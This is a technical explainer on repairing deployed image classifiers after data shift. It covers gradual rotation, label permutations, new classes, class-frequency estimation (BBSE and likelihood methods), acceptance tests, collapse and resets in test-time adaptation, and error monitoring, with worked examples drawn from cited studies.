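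They trained a convolutional network on labelled digits turned by 0 to 5 degrees. It then received unlabelled digits at angles that rose slowly from 5 to 60 degrees. For each group in turn, the network predicted the labels, dropped its least confident predictions and trained on the rest. Each digit appeared at only one angle, so the network couldn't follow an individual digit as it turned. The final test used digits between 55 and 60 degrees:

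| Training on unlabelled digits | Accuracy at 55–60 degrees |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Only digits at the final angles | 33% |
| All angles mixed together | 38% |
| All angles in order | 88% |

The last two rows use the same images, so nearly all of the improvement comes from their order.

In a simple case, two classes are arrows from a centre point, one pointing right and one pointing left, with a vertical line as the boundary between them. If both arrows turn by 20 degrees, each is still on its own side of the line, so the classifier labels them correctly and retraining on those labels turns the boundary to match. Six such steps cover 120 degrees without a mistake. After a single jump of 120 degrees, each arrow is on the wrong side, so the classifier swaps the labels and retraining fits the swapped labels perfectly.

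The ten classes of handwritten digits lie much closer together than the classes in this example, so the safe step is far smaller. Kumar and colleagues also show that the form of the labels matters. If the network trains on its own probabilities, its current weights already fit them, so training leaves the weights unchanged. Training on definite labels, such as "7" instead of "80% 7", does change the weights, as does regularisation, which limits their size.

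The method requires the classifier's owner to keep images from every stage of the rotation. It can't help after a sudden 180-degree rotation, as in MNIST-flip, because there are no images in between.

### Telling a 6 from a 9

When each digit has its own random angle, a 6 and a 9 can be impossible to tell apart. Assume that every angle is equally likely and that a 9 is exactly an upside-down 6. Turned 6s and turned 9s then look the same as a group, so any rule gets about half of them wrong. These two digits make up about 20% of MNIST, and even a classifier that reads the others perfectly scores only

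0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

Canonicalisation can't overcome this limit because both orientations look like typical digits. If the camera can only tilt by 20 degrees either way, restricting the search to that range removes the ambiguity.

Handwriting gives other clues for telling a 6 from a 9, since many people write a 9 with a straight stem and a 6 with a curved one. Lindner and colleagues reached 98.1% accuracy with a trained score on digits at every possible angle. Even if all the remaining errors were 6s and 9s, about 90% of those two digits would be classified correctly, far more than the 50% expected if shape gave no clue. The 90% limit is therefore a useful warning for symbols that are identical when rotated, but it doesn't hold for MNIST.

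It also can't explain why repairs do so badly on MNIST-rotate, where the methods of Kauschke and Lehmann mostly averaged between 67% and 75%. The widening range of angles is one reason, but the range stops growing when it reaches 180 degrees at image 65,000. In the last five batches, the patch alone still scored only 71% to 73% on the fully connected and residual networks.

A shortage of training examples at large angles probably matters more. If the range widens steadily and angles are spread evenly within it, only about 4,600 of the 30,000 digit images that arrive during the widening are rotated by more than 90 degrees, or roughly 460 per digit, spread over half a circle. An owner with labelled source images could train the patch on as many rotated copies as they liked before the camera moved.

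## Correcting changed labels, new classes and class frequencies

Turning a digit upright helps only if the classifier's labels still mean what they did in training. When they don't, people tend to call it a "label change", a term that covers four problems that need different repairs.

| Problem | Mail-room example | First repair to try | Target labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, new names | Every 2 now counts as a 4, and every 4 as a 2 | A lookup table after the network | A few per class |
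| New images under old names | The letters A–J replace the digits but use the codes 0–9 | A new classifier on the old network's features | Many per class |
| New classes | Letters join the digits in postcodes | Extra outputs or class averages | Some for each new class |
| New class frequencies | A new region sends far more 1s | Corrected probabilities | None, if labelled source images remain |

### Translating the old answers

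In CIFAR-Flip, each label y becomes 9 − y. Lee and colleagues retrained the last layer, but because the change only permutes the labels, the owner can correct it without retraining by passing each predicted label through a lookup table T, with T(0) = 9, T(1) = 8 and so on.

An owner who doesn't know the rule has to fill in the table from labelled images, because a permutation leaves no trace in the images themselves. Suppose all ten classes are equally common and the owner labels images at random. Once i classes have turned up, the next image shows a new one with probability (10 − i) / 10, which takes 10 / (10 − i) draws on average. Seeing all ten therefore takes

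10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29.3 draws

on average, and 51 draws for a 95% chance. The last missing class alone accounts for ten of the 29. An owner who is sure that the change is a permutation can fill in the last row by elimination, which cuts the average to about 19.

Using the old network to choose the images reduces the labelling further. It sorts the incoming photographs into ten piles, and the owner labels one from each. If 95% of the images in each pile belong there, all ten rows will be correct only 60% of the time. Labelling three per pile and taking the majority raises this to about 93%, for 30 labels in total.

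The table works less well when the new categories don't match the old ones one to one. Suppose a company merges its cat and dog categories into "pet". The table can map both old outputs to the same new label, but elimination no longer works, and the table uses only the winning class. If the network gives a photograph 30% for cat, 30% for dog and 40% for frog, the table returns "frog", although the probability of a pet is 60%. Adding the probabilities of the merged classes before choosing a label fixes this.

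Splitting a class is harder to correct. Suppose the mail room starts counting 7s with a crossbar separately from plain 7s. The network outputs "7" for both kinds, and T(7) can hold only one label. If the two kinds are equally common, the table mislabels half of the 7s, or about 5% of all digits. A retrained last layer can separate them if the activations it receives still differ between crossed and plain 7s. Otherwise the owner has to use activations from an earlier layer.

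### New images under old names

In MNIST-remap, Kauschke and Lehmann keep the labels 0–4 but replace the images, so a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 has to label the digits 5 to 9. A lookup table from old outputs to new labels would work if the network happened to send each new digit to a different old output, but nothing in its training encouraged that.

Suppose it reads half of the 5s as 3s, the other half as 0s, and all of the 8s as 3s. Old output 3 then contains twice as many 8s as 5s. The best table gives that output the label for 8s and gets every 5 in it wrong. In general,

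best table accuracy = Σ_k max_j P(old output k and new label j)

The owner can estimate this by adding up the largest count in each column of a labelled sample's confusion matrix and dividing by the number of images. The estimate is a little optimistic because the owner picks the best entries and scores them on the same sample.

If the result is too low, the repair has to use the features. The small convolutional network computes 128 activations before its last layer, but the table uses only which output was highest. Two digits that share an old output can still differ clearly in their activations, which is why patches did well on MNIST-remap.

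### Adding an output, and why the newest classes win

A network with ten outputs can't predict an eleventh class. The direct remedy is to add a score, s_new = w_new · z + b_new, and apply softmax to all eleven scores. Training the new weights requires images of both the new class and the original ten.

This happens because of how the usual training loss, cross-entropy, changes the scores. For an image with true label y, one step of gradient descent pushes the score of y up in proportion to 1 − p̂(y | x) and the score of every other class k down in proportion to p̂(k | x). If the network assigns a 60% probability to a letter S being a 5, the step pushes the score for 5 down strongly. Actual 5s in the training data would push it back up, but if the data contains only letters, the network gradually stops predicting 5. *SPARS* (2026) notes that the resulting bias can favour old or new classes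 but more often favours the new ones.

Storing some old images and mixing them in helps, but the order of training matters even when the numbers are equal. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, track this with a running total for each class k:

Q_k = Σ_n λ^(age of step n) × (+1 if the image belongs to class k, −1 if not)

With λ = 0.995, an image from 500 steps ago counts 8% as much as the latest one. If two classes have the same number of images, the one that came earlier therefore gets the lower Q. Ma and Zhu found that such classes have high precision but low recall, meaning that the network is usually right when it predicts one of them but misses many of their images.

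Their remedy weakens the downward push on classes with a low Q. They added it to five existing methods, each storing 20 images per old class, and taught the networks about 100 classes in 10 or 20 groups. Accuracy after the last group rose in every case, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. In a simpler set-up with 2,000 stored images, the benefit depended on the strength of the correction. Accuracy was 42.4% with the ordinary loss, 47.6% with the best settings and 36.9% when the correction was too steep.

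Ma and Zhu also describe three older corrections. One retrains the last layer on a small balanced set of images, another rescales the output weights of the new classes to match the old ones, and a third replaces the last layer with class averages. All three change only the last layer, so they can't repair damaged features.

### Class averages instead of output weights

A prototype classifier stores the average activations of each class and assigns an image to the nearest average. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) gives the common version, with f(x) for the activations of image x:

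μ_c = average of f(x) over the labelled images of class c

answer = the class c with the highest cosine similarity between f(x) and μ_c

A digit classifier can learn the letter S by averaging the activations of a few labelled examples. The digits' averages don't change, so adding a letter can't erase a digit class, although some images of digits may now lie closer to the new average than to their own. The method needs no gradients or stored images. *MAUPITI* (2026) uses it on a type of infrared sensor that has only a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

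Class averages, or prototypes, are imprecise when computed from few images. With five images, the typical error in each feature is 45% of the spread between individual images, and with 50 it is 14%. *Unlocking Prototype Potential* (2026) warns that such errors accumulate as more small classes arrive. The averages also go out of date if anyone retrains the layers below them, so prototypes suit a frozen network. According to *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026), outdated averages again bias the answers towards the latest classes, and the owner can't recompute them without the old images.

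### Noticing an unknown class

All this assumes that somebody has noticed the new class. The network's probabilities are a poor way to detect one, because softmax always divides 100% among the known classes, so a digit classifier may well label a letter A as a 4 with high confidence. Distance to the known classes is a more natural measure, because a letter can be closer to the 4s than to any other digit and still be much further from them than a real 4 is.

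In the 2024 thesis *A Streaming Approach to Data Discrepancy Detection and Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks*, Chambers monitored a network's internal activations for signs of new classes in a stream of images, then adapted the network. Chambers reported accuracy 24% above the next-best method that combined detection with adaptation.

A more recent experiment leaves the network frozen. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, took features from DINOv2, a large collection of vision transformers trained without labels, using a mid-sized version. They split each dataset's classes in half and built the first classifier from one half. Images from both halves then arrived in random order, 50 per class. For each image with features z, the system did the following:

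1. It measured the distance from z to each class average μ_c, √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)). The matrix Σ describes how features usually vary within a class, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that normally varies little.
2. It subtracted the distance from z to the average of all the original training images.
3. If no known class was close enough, or if the image looked like a new class with few examples so far, it asked for a label. In the experiment, the dataset supplied the answer.
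4. If the label belonged to a new class, it updated that class's average. After 30 updates, it treated the class as known.

The table compares the final accuracy over all classes with that of MIR, the best competing method on average, and with that of retraining the whole transformer on the original and new labelled images together.

| Dataset | New-class detection (F-score) | Class averages | MIR | Full retraining |
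|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 96.7% | 95.6% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 81.2% | 89.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 80.6% | 81.7% | 80.6% | 85.9% |

The comparison favors MIR because it stored 5,000 old images and Kaymak and colleagues also specified which images were new. When the new classes arrived in five separate groups, MIR's average accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.9%, while the class-average method stayed above 87%. Full retraining did poorly on CIFAR-10, probably because each old class had 90 times as many images as each new one.

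Detection was much less reliable than classification. The F-score combines precision and recall, and Kaymak and colleagues set their threshold to make the two similar. On CIFAR-100, the system therefore missed roughly one in five images it should have flagged, and roughly one in five of its label requests was unnecessary. Setting the threshold this way would also be hard without examples of the new classes.

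The results depend heavily on the frozen features. With a smaller transformer trained without classes similar to those in the tests, accuracy on TinyImageNet was 55.7%. In a small digit network, the features may be the main limit on accuracy. Giving each new class its own matrix instead of using the shared Σ lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 85.3% to 82.9%, presumably because 50 images are too few to estimate a matrix.

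### Working out the new frequencies

Correcting for a change in class frequencies requires no new outputs and often no new labels. Suppose the mail room also has a classifier that separates handwritten addresses from printed ones. It was trained on equal numbers of each. It flags 90% of handwritten addresses as handwritten (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80% of printed ones unflagged (its specificity). This month it flags 34% of the post. Many of those flags are mistakes, so the true share of handwritten addresses isn't 34%.

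Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to recover the true share. Their main assumption is that images within each class look the same as before. The classifier's answer ŷ depends only on the image, so it also makes the same mistakes within each class at the same rates:

p_target(ŷ = i | y = j) = p_source(ŷ = i | y = j)

Adding up over the true classes gives

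p_target(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p_source(ŷ = i | y = j) p_target(y = j)

The owner can count the left side on unlabelled target images and measure the error rates on held-out labelled source images. Only the new frequencies are unknown. Put the error rates in a matrix C, the observed shares of each answer in a vector m and the new frequencies in a vector π, and the equation becomes m = C π, so

π = C⁻¹ m

For the addresses, let r be the share of handwritten ones:

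0.34 = 0.90 r + 0.20 (1 − r), so r = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%

This method is called black-box shift estimation (BBSE). Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to epidemiology in the 1960s, and *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes BBSE as a rediscovery of a method for estimating class frequencies.

BBSE also requires that the source data include every target class and that C have an inverse. If a classifier flagged handwritten and printed addresses equally often, the denominator would be zero. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that small errors grow well before the denominator reaches zero. Dividing by 0.70 turns a one-percentage-point error in the share of flags into a 1.4-point error. A weaker classifier with a denominator of 0.10 would turn it into a 10-point error.

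With 1,000 target images, the 95% margin on the estimate of 20% is about 4 points, ignoring errors in C. Matching that margin by labelling a random sample would take about 350 labels. The arithmetic can also give impossible answers, such as an r of −7% if the classifier flagged 15% of the post. The usual fix is to replace negative values with zero, but with 1,000 images such a result is unlikely to be chance, and the images may have changed too.

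### Correcting the scores

Once the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule adjusts each probability without any retraining:

p_target(i | x) = (π_i / ρ_i) p̂(i | x) / Σ_j (π_j / ρ_j) p̂(j | x)

where ρ_i is the source frequency of class i. Take an address that the classifier considers 70% likely to be handwritten. Handwritten addresses have gone from 50% to 20%, a ratio of 0.4, and printed ones from 50% to 80%, a ratio of 1.6. The corrected probability is

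0.4 × 0.70 / (0.4 × 0.70 + 1.6 × 0.30) = 0.28 / 0.76 ≈ 0.37

The answer changes from "handwritten" to "printed". With the new frequencies, an address needs an old score above 80% to count as handwritten.

That cut-off assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but a 37% chance of a tumour may well justify another test. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which draws on 30 medical classification tasks, therefore treats choosing the decision rule as a separate step, after estimating the frequencies and recalibrating the scores.

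### The likelihood alternative

BBSE in its basic form uses only the winning class and ignores how confident the network was. A method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 uses the probabilities themselves, and looks for the frequencies that make the target images most likely:

1. Start with the source frequencies.
2. Correct every image's probabilities with the current estimate, using Bayes' rule as above.
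3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target images. This is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose for simplicity that the address classifier reports only two values. From its error rates, a flagged address should get a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%, and any other address 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 11%. With 34% of the post flagged, the first average is 35%. The next two rounds give 28% and 25%, and the estimate eventually settles at 20%, the same as the BBSE estimate.

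The method takes the probabilities at face value, and neural networks are often overconfident. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) notes that it does worse than BBSE when applied without any correction for this. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, first adjust the scores s_i on held-out source images:

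p̂(i | x) = exp(s_i / T + b_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T + b_j)

T reduces overconfidence in general, and the offsets b_i correct a tendency to predict some classes too often. The method also takes the source frequencies from the average of these adjusted probabilities instead of counting labels, so it reports no change when nothing has changed. With these two steps, it generally matched or beat BBSE on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of the retina. The paper also proves that the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

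*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives mathematical support for the method's observed robustness. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) revise the estimate after each image instead of going over the whole batch repeatedly. For an owner with labelled source images, calibration followed by the likelihood method is a good default, and BBSE is a useful check when the classifier outputs only predicted classes.

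### When the images have changed as well

Both methods fail if the appearance of images within a class changes. Suppose 20% of the addresses are handwritten, but dirty glass cuts the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. It now flags 0.6 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 28% of the post, and BBSE estimates that only 11% is handwritten. The correction then requires an old score above 89% instead of 80%, so the classifier misses even more handwritten addresses.

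Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found this kind of harm on photographs of white blood cells. They trained simple classifiers on features from 15 frozen networks, then tested them on three datasets from other laboratories and scanners, each with six mixes of cell types. BBSE lowered the average macro-F1 score in all 18 combinations, by 0.035 on average. Macro-F1 gives rare cell types as much weight as common ones, while frequency correction favours common classes, so the choice of measure may explain some of the loss. It can't explain the whole loss, because BBSE also did harm when all cell types were equally common.

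Recomputing the mean and spread of the features on target images, as in the repair for batch normalisation, helped with balanced mixes but lowered the score by 0.07 with a realistic mix, in which one cell type dominates. Sharma and Tapadiva got better results by using the classifier to predict each cell's type, averaging the features within each predicted type, and giving every type equal weight in the overall mean. This raised the average score in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 on average, although 29 of the 270 individual results got worse. Adding BBSE afterwards made almost no difference. They recommend batches of more than 32 images.

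Class frequencies can also change in only part of the data, for example when a disease spreads mainly among older patients. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) models this kind of change, and its method did better than a BBSE-type method and the likelihood method in nine tests on a lung disease.

It is especially hard to confirm that a class has disappeared. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) tested detectors for missing classes on 720 artificial patient groups. The best detector's F-score was 0.995 when nothing else had changed and 0.543 when appearance and frequencies had both shifted strongly. Two recalibrated detectors flagged a missing class in nearly every group with shifted frequencies, even when no class was missing.

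Before trusting a frequency estimate, an owner can use a labelled sample to check whether error rates within each class have changed. About 50 labelled handwritten addresses are usually enough to detect a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 60%.

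## Checking that the repair worked and did no damage

A repaired classifier can be more accurate on average and still misclassify images from a class that the old one classified well. To detect this, the owner has to compare both models' predictions on the same labelled images. This comparison works for any repair, whether it changed the pixels, the weights or only the outputs.

### An acceptance test

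1. Save a copy of the old model. Before testing, write down what the repair must achieve, for example 84% accuracy overall with no class more than five points worse than before.
2. Label a random sample of target images that played no part in training the repair or choosing its settings.
3. Run both models on the sample and compare their accuracy overall, for each class and under each condition, such as each scanner. New normalisation statistics, for example, helped greatly on noisy photographs but did slight harm on mildly brightened ones.
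4. Count the images that only the repaired model gets right, and those that only the old model got right.
5. If the old conditions may return, run both models on labelled source images too. If the meaning of the labels has changed for good, translate the source labels first.
6. Record the number of labels, the computing time, the memory and the delay.

Here is a made-up result for 1,000 speckled digits, 100 from each class:

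| True digit | Images | Right before | Right after | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 3 | 23 |
| 7 | 100 | 60 | 92 | 35 | 3 |
| The other eight | 800 | 590 | 688 | 118 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 850 | 156 | 46 |

Accuracy rises from 74% to 85%, which meets the overall target, but the repair fails the test because accuracy on 1s drops by 20 points. Half of the newly wrong answers are 1s, although 1s make up only a tenth of the sample. The repair has probably made the network too likely to classify a single stroke as a 7. Accuracy on the other nine digits rises by 14.4 points, so the old model would be more accurate in a mail room where 1s make up more than about 42% of the digits.

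A repair that passes on accuracy can still be ruled out by the time and resources it needs (step 6). The survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) measures computation, elapsed time and graphics memory alongside accuracy, and finds that many methods depend on large batches. If a mail room scans two digits a second and adapts its classifier in batches of 200, each batch takes 100 seconds to fill. Collecting labels takes longer. The patch on MNIST-remap needed about 3,000 labelled digits to recover, which would take clerks a month at 100 digits a day.

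### When the old images come back

Step 5 matters because the damage from a repair may not show until the scanner is clean again. Kauschke and Lehmann tested this with their stream of digits that turn upside down and later return to upright. By the time the digits returned to upright, the networks with retrained last layers and those with every weight updated had lost accuracy on upright ones.

Patching with an error estimator suffered just as much because of faulty routing, even though the base classifier was intact and could still classify upright digits. For 20,000 images the estimator had trained only on upside-down digits, most of which the base classifier gets wrong, so it had presumably learned to send nearly everything to the patch. The patch had also trained only on upside-down digits. The base classifier was right and wrong about the same kinds of image throughout, so the estimator's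 task had not changed, but its training data no longer included the kind that the base classifier gets right.

Kauschke and Lehmann fixed this with rehearsal. They stored batches of upright digits and mixed them one to one with each new batch when training the estimator. With rehearsal, the system used the base classifier again as soon as the upright digits returned. Accuracy on the upside-down digits was slightly lower while the system adapted, because the estimator had to represent both kinds of image. The evidence comes from a single stream, but rehearsal needs little storage, about half a megabyte for a batch of 700 digits.

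An owner can also avoid rehearsal by testing the base classifier on each labelled batch and switching back to it when its accuracy recovers. Detecting the recovery takes one batch, so up to 700 digits go to the wrong network in the meantime.

Both options need labels, and rehearsal also needs source images. Maharana and colleagues note that methods for continual test-time adaptation usually have no source images to replay, so they use the original model as a fixed reference. The model's owner should therefore always keep a copy of the original.

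### Settings that nobody could have chosen

Published accuracies can overstate what a repair will do for an owner, because many depend on settings such as the learning rate. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ten adaptation methods and found them very sensitive to their settings. Good settings are hard to find because each update changes the model that processes the next batch. To measure each method's best performance, the researchers used the test images' labels to choose settings. An owner without those labels will usually get lower accuracy.

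Luck explains some of the difference. Suppose 16 settings are all truly 80% accurate and make independent errors. The best of them will score about 87% on average on 100 test images but less than 81% on 10,000, so luck matters little in large benchmarks. The bigger problem there is that a researcher can use the labels to pick a setting that really is better but that the owner had no way to find.

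Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much this matters by choosing settings in several ways. These are two methods' accuracies on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted network scored 18.0%:

| How they chose the settings | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test images | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3% | 32.3% |
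| Accuracy on source images after adapting | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| Accuracy on another corrupted dataset | 31.1% | 14.6% |
| Lowest entropy on the test images | 1.5% | 2.0% |

With settings chosen using all the test labels, EATA beats TENT by 4.6 points. With settings chosen on another dataset, EATA does worse than the unadapted network, while TENT does almost as well as before. EATA has more settings to choose, so its performance depends more on access to the test labels. Choosing settings by entropy, which both methods already minimise, gives very poor results for both.

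Settings chosen with 100 labels usually came within one point of the accuracy of the best settings, though not for EATA on ImageNet-C. An owner with 200 labels might therefore use half to choose the settings and half for the acceptance test.

Researchers can avoid the leak by fixing settings in advance. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing them on a held-out set of corruptions and then testing on different datasets. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain recordings, keeps each method's default settings because tuning them for each dataset would leak information about the target. There is still no reliable substitute for labels when choosing settings. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), a study of outlining structures in medical images, reports that entropy and the consistency of predictions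 fluctuate too much under shift to be a dependable guide.

Good settings can also stop working as the stream gets longer. When Cygert and colleagues chose TENT's settings on another dataset, it scored 59.6% on CIFAR-100-C. When they repeated the test images ten times, TENT scored 28.7% with settings chosen the same way and 60.4% with the best settings.

### Collapse on long streams

A camera may run for years, but most tests of adaptation end after a few thousand batches. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million corrupted photographs in which the kind of damage gradually changes, such as from fog to rain. They adjusted the severity to keep the difficulty roughly constant, so a fall in accuracy suggests a problem with the adapting model rather than harder images. They define collapse as doing worse than the same network without adaptation.

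Their own method adapts like ETA, which is EATA without the penalty against forgetting, but resets the network to its original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The table gives the average accuracy of a 50-layer residual network. The short stream has 750,000 images.

| Method | Short stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
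| New statistics for each batch | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA and CoTTA appear to work on the short stream, but on the medium long stream both do worse than the unadapted network. Periodic resets raise ETA's accuracy on that stream from 1.1% to 38.9%. CoTTA collapses even though it restores 0.1% of its weights at every step. Recomputing the statistics for each batch avoids collapse because errors from earlier batches don't carry over.

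EATA avoids collapse here, but with a vision transformer on the medium stream it scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. RDumb scored 50.2%. Across nine networks on that stream, RDumb beat EATA on seven and trailed by less than half a percentage point on the other two. An elaborate method should therefore beat periodic resetting before an owner devotes extra memory or computation to it.

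Resets have drawbacks too. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply just after each reset because the network has to adapt again from the start. It also points out that one fixed reset interval is unlikely to suit every stream. The alternative it proposes performs about as well as RDumb and has no interval to tune.

Other methods try to reset only when necessary. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets the network when its predictions drift, and reports gains of two to three points over RDumb on the medium stream. Each run used a million images, so the result doesn't cover the full length that Press and colleagues tested. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, choose which parts of the network to reset as well as when, and try to recover useful knowledge that the reset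 removed. They report the clearest benefits under difficult conditions.

If the same conditions keep returning, resetting discards what the network learned about them and will need again. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports lower error than periodic resetting on four datasets at every reset interval it tried, including one that reset the model exactly when each corruption ended. These methods improve on RDumb by refining its resets or making them unnecessary, but they don't make it safe to adapt indefinitely without checks.

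### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

An acceptance test covers the model as it was that day. If the model goes on adapting, the owner also needs an alarm, preferably one that doesn't require new labels every week. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, follow the average error since deployment,

R_t = (1/t) Σ_k (error rate of model k on batch k)

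where model k is the version in use for batch k. The alarm sounds when

L_t > U + ε

where L_t is a lower bound on R_t, U is an upper bound on the original model's error rate on source data, and ε is the rise that the owner will tolerate. The bound L_t holds at all times together with a chosen probability, so the owner can look after every batch without adding to the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow such repeated checks.

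The difficulty is to calculate L_t without labels. The monitor flags an image when the model's highest class probability is too low. By simple counting,

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged

The owner can observe only the share flagged. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, averaged over the target stream, the share flagged but right is no larger than its value on source data plus the target share of wrong images that escape the flag. Substituting this into the equation gives

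error rate ≥ share flagged on target − share flagged but right on source

Suppose the monitor flags 15% of speckled digits, and that 2% of clean digits were flagged but classified correctly. Subtracting the 2% gives a lower bound of 13% on the error rate for speckled digits. If 4% of the speckled digits are flagged but correct and 3% are wrong but not flagged, the true error rate is 14% and the bound holds. If 8% are flagged but correct and 1% are wrong but not flagged, the true error rate is only 8%. The assumption behind the bound then fails, and the monitor may raise a false alarm. The full method subtracts a further margin for sampling error.

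Since TENT makes a network more confident over time, a fixed cut-off would flag fewer and fewer images. The monitor therefore recalculates the cut-off after each update by running the current model on labelled source images (1,000 in the experiments). An owner without source data can't do this.

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods on four streams with a tolerance of five percentage points and a false-alarm limit of 20%. The alarm stayed silent on unaltered photographs and on satellite images whose error rose but stayed within the tolerance. On severely noisy photographs, it sounded within 25 batches. When they made TENT collapse with a very high learning rate, the monitor detected it shortly after the network began to put every image in one class. With methods that adapt only the last layer, low confidence was a poor warning sign and the alarm failed under severe noise.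 The distance to the nearest class prototype worked better.

The assumption held for most of the stream in nearly every test of an adapting model, but checking it requires target labels. It also protects only against false alarms. Like any detector that doesn't use target labels, the monitor misses a label swap, so a small labelled sample is still needed at regular intervals wherever labels might change.

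Averaging the error rate over all batches since deployment can also delay the alarm considerably. If a network has a 1% error rate for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 31%, the average takes another 200 batches to rise by five percentage points, even with every label available. Restarting the monitor after each accepted repair shortens this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

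### Hostile images

Adaptation also lets the people who send images influence the model. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) found that hostile images in a batch can mislead all six methods tested. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) still finds this danger and reports that statistics of the model's predictions may not reveal it.

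A sensible precaution is to adapt only on images from trusted sources and use the frozen model for all others. If several customers share a service, each can have a separate adapted copy, so that one customer's images never update another's model. Recomputed normalisation statistics need the same separation. The owner can also limit the size of each update and test new weights on a private labelled set before using them. That test may miss harm confined to a few unusual images, so for decisions with serious consequences, the owner should also compare the adapted model's output with the frozen model's and have a person check any disagreement.

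### Keep, reset or retrain

A repair is worth keeping if it meets the limits set before the test, beats the old model on recent labelled images and does no unacceptable harm to any class. If the old conditions may return, the repaired model also has to pass a test on source data, or there has to be a reliable way to switch back to the old model. A repaired model that stays fixed needs retesting when the data change again, while one that keeps adapting needs an alarm, occasional labels and a saved copy of every accepted version.

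The owner should reset an adapting model when it does worse than the frozen original on the same labelled images, or when it predicts a few classes much more often than they occur. Restoring the last accepted version avoids some of the accuracy drop that follows a full reset. If that version also fails either check, the original weights are safer. When the original does well enough on the current images, adaptation can stay off.

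Full retraining becomes the better choice when repairs keep missing the target, even when each starts from a fresh copy of the original network, or when fixing one class repeatedly damages another. It can also be worth the cost when the repair passes. Suppose the repaired network misreads 15% of 10,000 digits a day and a pilot run suggests that a new one would misread 3%. Retraining would prevent 1,200 mistakes a day, so if it costs as much as 60,000 mistakes, it would recover its cost in 50 days. The new network then has to pass the same acceptance test, with the repaired model as the baseline.

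## How well synthetic shifts represent real change

Before running an acceptance test on their own images, a classifier's owner has to choose a few candidate repairs from published results. Most of those results come from images that researchers altered on purpose, so a repair that does well on artificial speckles may not work on real dirt.

### What synthetic tests control and what they leave out

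A tester who adds speckles to an image of a digit still has the clean original, so running the classifier on both versions shows which errors the speckles caused. The tester also knows the correct label and can add noise until the classifier fails. Collections of real dirty scans rarely have all of these advantages.

The standard corruption benchmarks are much simpler than real use. Maharana and colleagues point out that they present 15 kinds of damage in a fixed order, all at the highest severity, and never introduce a new class. In real use, the sensor, class frequencies and scenes can all change at once. *MoETTA* (2025) tests part of this by mixing corrupted photographs with sketches, artistic renditions and difficult natural photographs in one stream. A second version of the stream adds clean images.

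Real images also tend to arrive in runs of the same class, while benchmarks usually shuffle them. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) recomputed normalisation statistics on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class, and accuracy fell below 50%. Accuracy stayed high when they left the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers unchanged, probably because later layers respond more to an image's class. A classifier's owner could also try leaving the later layers unchanged if their images arrive in runs.

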